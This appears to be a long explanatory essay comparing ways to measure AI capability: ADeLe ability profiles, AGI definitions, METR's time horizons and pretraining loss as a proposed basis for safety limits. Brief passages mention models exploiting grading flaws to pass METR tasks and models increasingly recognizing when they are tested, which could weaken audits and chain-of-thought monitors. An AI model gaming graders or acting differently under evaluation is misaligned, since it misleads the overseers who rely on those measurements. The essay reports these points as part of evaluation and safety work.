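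Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and isn't the share of predictions that were correct. The difference matters because o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to succeed would be 84% accurate but have an AUROC of 0.5.

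Predictions for o1, the strongest model in the study, were much worse on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions. Current models are far stronger than o1, so the published figures may not apply to them. The researchers propose extending the scales by re-rating the hardest questions on a range of 5 to 10, which would keep older scores comparable.

A profile can also explain results that seem to conflict. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. Taken separately, the two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason, but a single reasoning level on a common scale is consistent with both.

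### Ten human abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. It divides the list into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score.

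| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

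GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every row, so it is ahead under any weights. The totals, however, depend on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%, and if the three kinds of memory counted double, it would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one of many reasonable choices. They also warn that a system could score 90% with no ability to store new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

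The individual scores involve judgment too. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from leaked questions and saturation, but two people can grade the same model differently.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the plain average because it lets strength in one area make up for total failure in another. He applies several kinds of average to the same ten areas and gets very different results for GPT-5.

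- The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, gives 58% (a point higher than the total in the table).
- The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 16%.
- The harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more, gives 0%.
- Fourati's own measure, which averages over a range of such rules from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, gives 24%.

The 16% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one hundredth, still a very low score, would have given about 39%.

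Fourati supports his 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of human abilities and a percentage of solved puzzles measure different things. His objection to the plain average is stronger, because a system that can't remember yesterday's instructions is badly limited in many jobs, however much mathematics it knows. How limited it is depends on the job, so no single averaging rule can be right for every job.

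### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids a single total score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

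Evaluators would test an AI system on many private tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with three hypothetical systems but do not score a real one. They think existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academics to fill those gaps.

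A profile of ten percentiles can mislead, even though each one is easy to interpret. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. They are correlated, so more people would, but most of the sample would still fail. A system can therefore miss the standard and still be more versatile than most people.

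Percentiles also stop being informative at the top, because two systems that outperform everyone in the sample get the same score even if one is much better.

### The list and the reference group

Both lists omit abilities that others might include. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the human theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six as physical or sensory. Adding back smell, touch and movement as three equally weighted areas, on which GPT-5 would presumably score zero, would lower its total from 57% to 44%. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Dropping speed from Hendrycks and colleagues' list would raise GPT-5's total to 60%.

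*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists developed the theory independently of any claim about AI, which protects it from one kind of bias. But its long record with people doesn't settle how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them or what counts as a pass. These are new decisions, and evaluators should disclose them.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to let the system use tools. Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose a system's parts and may be unable to separate them. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They also note that a history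 test with internet access measures search instead of memory, and they let each test's designers decide whether to allow tools.

Researchers can derive a list of abilities from test scores instead of choosing one themselves. *Factor analysis* does this by looking for a small number of underlying abilities that would explain which scores rise and fall together. In a 2026 essay, the ADeLe Team objects that the results change with the models in the sample. If every current model has a particular ability, that ability explains none of the differences between them, and the analysis will miss it. Of three analyses of language models, one found three underlying abilities, another found one, and the third found two.

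The team's answer is to write a list in advance and test how well it predicts, and they say the initial choice of list matters little if the predictions are good. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether to give a model a particular job, because a useful prediction doesn't require the one true list of abilities. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a model's abilities are. The original study found that six of the ratings predict nearly as well as all 19, so predictive success can't show that a model has 18 distinct abilities.

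### Forecasts and rules

Eighteen scores are harder to use than one. A forecaster needs a trend for each ability, and a regulator must decide what to do about a model that is above the limit on some abilities and below it on others.

For a specific task, though, the profile can give a better forecast than the average. Suppose a task demands level 5 in both logical and spatial reasoning. The best model is at 4.5 in logical reasoning and gains 0.5 a year, and it is at 4.0 in spatial reasoning and gains 0.2 a year. Its average is 4.25 and rises by 0.35 a year, so the average alone would suggest that it will reach level 5 in about two years. The profile shows that spatial reasoning will take five years to get there. This assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal gains, which is as uncertain for ADeLe's levels as for an index.

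A regulator worried about one dangerous task could likewise rate its demands and restrict any model that meets all of them, whatever its average. The regulator would have to set the limits below those demands, because an ability level marks the point where a model succeeds half the time, and someone who can try repeatedly needs a much lower success rate. Such a rule would also miss the model's *propensities*, or what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure these as well as abilities, and Burnell and colleagues agree that they affect how safe a system is.

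The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) offers policymakers a simpler profile, in which experts assign each model a level on several scales. The ADeLe Team considers its own method more robust because it starts from test results, but accepts that the OECD's may suit policymakers. The team thinks METR's time horizon, published a few weeks after ADeLe, became arguably the most influential idea in AI evaluation that year, mostly because people could easily understand it. The time horizon resembles ADeLe's volume rating, which the team found to be a very good predictor, though combining that rating with the others gives better predictions.

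## Human timing: task length as a measure of ability

METR reports its time horizon in hours, which have a true zero and need no explanation. An ECI score of 150, by contrast, means nothing on its own, because Epoch AI chose the zero and the units. Human timing also puts very easy and very hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody has written a single test with questions easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and placed each task by how long it takes a skilled person.

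### From human times to a horizon

METR's researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first hire professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and time them on the tasks, giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asking them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The original tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours. According to The Decoder, training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, takes about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

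The model then attempts the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, models made about eight attempts at each task in the original study and now make six. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers choose a harness before the main runs, using a small separate group of tasks. After the main runs, they look for passes the model got by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and rescore them.

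Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, ln is the natural logarithm, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The slope, β, sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%. Epoch has to infer each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, but METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes people, so the horizon, unlike an index, is tied to a measure from outside AI testing.

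A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far from even on a particular two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

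### How much the success rate matters

In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These two figures determine the slope β in the formula ln(odds of success) = β × ln(h/t), where h is the 50% time horizon and t is the task's length. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so ln 4 = β × ln(289/27) and β = 1.39 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5 (2^0.58).

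The same curve gives a length for every other success rate.

| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

Only the 50% and 80% figures come from METR. The others are calculated from the formula and show how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate.

The 99% row is not a measurement. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom ends separately. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98% and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

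The rigid curve can also produce strange results at 50%, where a better record can give a shorter horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that if we edit the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### The trend and its revisions

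Lee lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025 METR estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revision that enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed the software that runs the tests. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision.

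| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row understates the change because METR reused its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The differences in the other rows are large. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while 131 days means 7-fold and 89 days means 17-fold.

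The trend became steeper because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. The software change mattered less. On the original tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. Both changes were well within the margins of error.

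Those margins are wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 originally ran from 109 to 1,225 minutes. With the revised tasks, METR estimated 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR then corrected a calculation error in March, and Lewis gives the figure as 293 minutes. The METR author says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### The limit at 16 hours

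The interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider, from 5 to 66 hours. Of 19 software tasks rated at more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, 4 of them reliably, and never solved the other five (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is wide because five unsolved tasks are too few to show how quickly the model's success rate falls on longer tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, she expected it to exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

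In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and declined to give an exact figure. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours, a range the tasks cover much better.

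METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

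Others have estimated long horizons by converting index scores. Naam describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organization 80,000 Hours, that uses Anthropic's internal index to put the horizon of the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. The conversion assumes that the past relation between the index and the horizon still holds at lengths where METR has hardly any tasks to check it.

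Longer tasks are also harder to time. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. According to the METR author, a colleague warned that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if these estimates are consistently too high or too low.

A more basic problem is that a very long task may not be a single task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Cotra points out that people can hardly divide the work of fixing one failing software test, but can divide most month-long projects. If every large project were a collection of smaller ones, an AI that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could manage copies of itself and complete projects of any size. A horizon above 80 hours would then tell us little. Cotra doubts this will fully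 work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need.

### Linear or exponential progress

The horizon's rise from 30 seconds to 12 hours appears as a sharp upward curve on an ordinary axis and as a nearly straight line on a logarithmic one. Lewis argues that neither chart shows how fast ability is growing. He plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. This raw score rose in a roughly straight line until about 2024, then in a steeper one. Each doubling of the horizon went with a gain of about 6 percentage points.

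The range of task lengths roughly accounts for the 6 points. From 1 second to 16 hours is a factor of 57,600, or just under 16 doublings. If METR had spread its tasks evenly over those doublings, a model whose horizon doubled would solve about another sixteenth of them, or 6%. The same test results can therefore appear as steady gains in score or as repeated doublings of the time horizon.

Lewis then shows what happens if we take the hours literally as amounts of ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is more than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so this one update would count for more than all earlier progress in AI. The halfway point between GPT-2 and GPT-5.4 would be roughly o3. The 80% horizons give a less extreme result, with the same update about 40% as large as all earlier progress.

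Adjusting the hours to account for unrealistic tasks doesn't solve this. If we decide that METR's tasks are five times easier than real work and divide every horizon by five, the last step is still larger than all the others together, because any change of the form ax + b preserves the relative sizes of the steps.

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that its natural scale is logarithmic, so horizons should not be subtracted. The METR author says that GPT-2's horizon could be anywhere from half a second to 3 seconds without changing the trend much, which puts Opus 4.5 about 12 to 15 doublings above it. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings, which seems about right for one very good release.

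Evidence from outside AI also supports this choice. Psychologists find that the times people take to complete a task are roughly symmetric around the middle on a logarithmic scale, and that a less able person tends to take a constant multiple of a more able person's time. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code, but few people would say this made them ten times more intelligent.

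Lewis replies that this defense is inconsistent with the popular conclusion that AI ability is growing exponentially. If each doubling of the horizon is an equal step of ability, then AI ability has grown linearly, at a faster rate since 2024. The exponential growth is in human working time, which rises very quickly as tasks get harder. A defender can still say that the horizon grows exponentially.

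The logarithm isn't exactly right either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that equal multiples of human time add equal amounts of difficulty for a machine. The resulting curve of difficulty against the logarithm of human time is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

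The flat stretch may explain part of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4, at 4 minutes, was near the lower end of the stretch, and o1, at 40 minutes, was just above it, so a small gain in ability could have produced much of the rise in the horizon between 2023 and late 2024. Lewis suspects a related effect where METR joined its set of very short tasks to its longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps, and steady gains on each step can make success on the whole chain jump, as in the earlier example of the ten-token answer. Scores would therefore rise faster at the join even if the model improved at a constant rate.

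These effects can't account for all of the recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, which was already above the flat stretch. Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes a year later, about 3.6 doublings. Even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would mean 2.4 doublings in a year, compared with 1.9 at the long-run rate.

Hours might also be the right scale for economic value, since employers pay for labor by the hour. A model that can do tasks twice as long would then be worth twice as much. The METR author disagrees, because doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that can be automated. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

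Forecasting when the horizon will reach a certain length doesn't require settling the argument about ability. METR's original trend predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6, that length is about 3.8 doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in early 2028 at 196 days per doubling, or in January 2027 at 89. The shape of the curve matters even more for longer forecasts. The METR author accepts that an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, changing one assumption about how much faster growth becomes moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

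### Who was timed

METR's hired professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They start with no knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would usually need less time.

If METR had timed people who worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative treatment of the human times. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another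 would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

METR defends leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That seems reasonable when someone lost interest or had a technical problem. But if people also gave up because a task was too hard, the times that remain come from the faster workers, and the task looks shorter than it is.

The trend is less secure if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR's figures for the longest tasks were twice what they should be, the error would account for one of the 12 or more doublings since GPT-2, which would hardly affect the long-run trend. But it would also account for one of the 3.6 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, making the recent rate much too high.

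Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, saying that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. He objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its researchers' peers. This is a good objection to any claim that a model has reached a particular number of hours, but a much weaker one to the doubling time, for the reasons above.

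### Which tasks, and how clean

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to other domains, it found similar exponential trends, but the horizons varied widely. Compared with the horizon on its original tasks, the horizon was about the same for mathematics and 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a computer as a person does, partly because models see poorly. A METR author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about 2 hours on METR's software tasks.

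These differences support an early objection by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the premise that human time measures their difficulty for a machine. One task, writing a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took experts almost 24 hours on average, and its instructions are 3,000 words long. A person may need hours because there is a lot to read and type, which takes a model little time. Conversely, people make coffee in minutes because they can already see and use their hands, which a machine may not be able to do.

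Within software, the time a task takes humans is clearly related to its difficulty for models, or METR's curves would not fit. But OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and models' success at them, even though price should roughly track hours of work. The METR author says the reason is still unknown.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, because software has to be able to grade them and so each has a definite right result. Witkin lists other differences that METR's researchers reported: no task involves working or competing with other agents, and few involve a scarce resource or a heavy penalty for mistakes. METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam puts the 80% horizon for real research work at 9 minutes inside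 Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI.

Grading by software also lets companies train their models on tasks much like METR's. The METR author says that a test will overstate real-world ability unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' training exercises, and that this is hard to achieve.

It isn't clear what a very long horizon would mean. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone for three years. The METR author says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks includes a conversation with a person.

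## Prediction error: one fixed measure proposed for the whole industry

METR, Epoch AI and the ARC Prize Foundation have to keep finding harder tasks as models improve. Measuring prediction error requires no tasks, because developers already train language models to predict text and record how far off the predictions are. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that the whole industry track prediction error and tie common limits to it. Twelve days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and argued that a limit needs more than this one measure.

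### Scoring a prediction

Before each token of a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The *cross-entropy loss* uses only the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token of the test text, and N is the number of tokens. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, so developers also call the loss *log-perplexity*.

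Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.39, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. The model did as well as if it had narrowed each token down to four equally likely candidates. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives a typical stretch of ten tokens a probability of about 1 in 20,000 (e^−9.9), while a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 1 in 2,000. Over a hundred tokens, the second model's probability is about ten billion times the first's.

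The average doesn't show which tokens a model predicted badly. One model might give each of four tokens a probability of 1/2, while another gives the first three a probability of 1 and the fourth 1/16. Both have a perplexity of 2. If the first three tokens are punctuation and the fourth is the result of a calculation, the first model is much more useful.

### Prediction as compression

In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that the best code for a message uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol with probability p. The three tokens in the example would take 1, 2 and 3 bits. To compress a file this way, the sender and receiver run the same model, and the sender transmits only the bits needed to identify each token given the model's predictions. The receiver can then rebuild the file exactly. A model with a lower loss produces a smaller file. Conversely, a compressor that gives some continuations shorter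 codes than others in effect predicts that those are more likely.

Shannon also used people as predictors. In 1951 he had them guess a text letter by letter, and from their mistakes he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the figure would be about 4.75 bits.

Some researchers treat compression as a measure of intelligence because the regularities in a text come partly from the things it describes. Someone who knows arithmetic can predict what follows "17 times 3 is", and someone who understands a program can often predict its next line. In 2006 Marcus Hutter, who defined the ideal agent AIXI, funded a prize based on this idea. The Hutter Prize pays people who compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia further than the previous record. The size of the decompression program counts too, so contestants gain nothing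 by storing the text inside it. Language-model developers don't count the size of the model, which can be far larger than the test text. They keep the model from storing the test text by holding that text out of training.

Compression largely avoids the reference-machine problem that undermined universal intelligence, because changing the machine hardly affects the size of a large compressed file. But someone still has to choose the file, and much of what makes text predictable has little to do with intelligence. A mediocre programmer who knew a company's naming habits might predict its code better than an excellent one who didn't.

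Loss became the standard measure of progress in pretraining because it falls so predictably. In 2020 Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published *scaling laws*, which describe how loss falls as developers use larger models, more data and more computing power. In their fit, ten times as much computing power lowered the loss by about 11%. Developers could therefore train a few small models and forecast a large one's loss. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind GPT-4.5 described pretraining as compression, which the article argues is why small improvements in loss can change a model's behavior so much.

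### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's essay for OpenAI gives losses for the company's pretrained models and connects them to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The perplexities in the table are calculated on the assumption that the losses use natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
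| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 2.0 | further major abilities, which he can't name |

The test text is OpenAI's internal codebase, and Pachocki says he chose it because the company relies on it most to judge its pretraining. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI discussion in which a speaker calls the codebase the company's best held-out text, since the code is not on the web. The discussion also includes a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code. Using private code protects the measure from contamination, which has damaged many public benchmarks.

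The figures have a true zero, so their ratios are meaningful. If the tokens are the same, the model at 0.76 would compress OpenAI's code into a file 23% smaller than GPT-3.5 would, but this does not mean it is 23% more intelligent. Equal steps in loss also need not be equal steps in ability. The step from 0.99 to 0.91 separates the first ChatGPT from GPT-4, and the step from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next window is about as large, but Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger leaps as loss approaches its lowest possible value.

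His strongest evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs came once it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. A sudden change is plausible even if the loss fell gradually, because a proof, like the ten-token answer in an earlier example, fails if one step is wrong. But the change was less sudden than it looks from that one figure, because GPT-5.6 Sol, whose pretrained model had a loss somewhere near 0.82, had already solved some open problems.

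The results also don't show that the lower loss was the cause. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, asks how much of the correlation arises because everything about the models improves over time. A newer model usually has better post-training as well as better pretraining. OpenAI could separate the two effects by applying the same post-training to an old and a new pretrained model and testing both on the same problems.

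The earlier record is harder for Pachocki to explain. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet Epoch's index rose by about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, progress that someone following only the loss would have missed. Loss began to fall quickly again in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only slightly to automated research.

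Pachocki's forecast for losses between 0.68 and 0.7 is hard to test because he doesn't say which abilities to expect. He writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. If a model at 0.69 does something impressive, that will only weakly support his forecast, since new models have regularly done impressive things whatever their loss. A stronger test would be to write down in advance what a model at 0.69 should be able to do that one at 0.76 can't.

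### A common limit

Pachocki wants a limit because AI may soon speed up the research that lowers the loss. He thinks a run of discoveries about pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could come as early as 2027, and he doubts that research on monitoring and alignment would keep up. He also expects current methods of auditing models to work less well in the next window, and models to recognize more often when someone is testing them.

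He therefore proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, and then set the next limit. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date. The limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone.

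Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

The second weakness matters more for customers than for regulators. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well must also predict its common mistakes, so a customer who wants correct answers needs a different test. A regulatory limit on loss requires only that models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

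### Comparing companies

Only Microsoft has compared its model directly with another company's. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a loss of 0.819 for the pretrained model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own test text, with OpenAI's permission. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the two companies' losses are comparable. Suleyman says the result puts MAI-2 roughly level with the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

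This is a good test of Pachocki's view that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and later stages mainly draw it out. If he is right, MAI-2 should roughly match GPT-5.6 Sol once Microsoft has given it comparable post-training. A large remaining gap would mean that two companies can build very different models from equally good predictors.

Companies usually use different tokenizers, so their losses per token can't be compared even on the same text. Suppose a file has 1,000 bytes. One company's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.8 nats per token. Another's cuts it into 200 longer tokens, and its model has a loss of 1.0. Multiplying each loss by the number of tokens gives 200 nats in both cases, so the models would compress the file to the same size. Suleyman suggests that companies report bits per byte instead, which would give both models a score of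 about 0.29.

The same problem may affect OpenAI's own record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. Larger vocabularies usually have longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then represent real progress that the chart doesn't show. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI has said the amount of held-out text is small.

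Bits per byte would put the scores in common units, but companies would still have to agree on a text. A model trained heavily on code will do well on OpenAI's codebase, but may do worse on novels and law reports than a model trained on those. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of his figures partly because they were trained on so little code that their losses on it would be a poor measure of their general ability. As with Dhar and colleagues' distribution of tasks, someone has to decide how much code, prose and mathematics the test should contain.

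A shared text also has to stay secret. If the companies publish it, it will end up in training data, and if one company keeps it, rivals have to send that company their models or trust its reported results. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's data a special case. An independent auditor could hold a private text and test models on it inside each company, which would also stop companies from choosing a favorable text. Mowshowitz suggests a more modest start, with every company publishing the losses of its successive models so that outsiders can track how fast each company's losses fall.

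Kaplan has now published Anthropic's loss curve in a reply. The chart runs from the first Claude to a powerful internal system, and loss falls over time, as it does on OpenAI's chart. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves, because the companies use different data and units.

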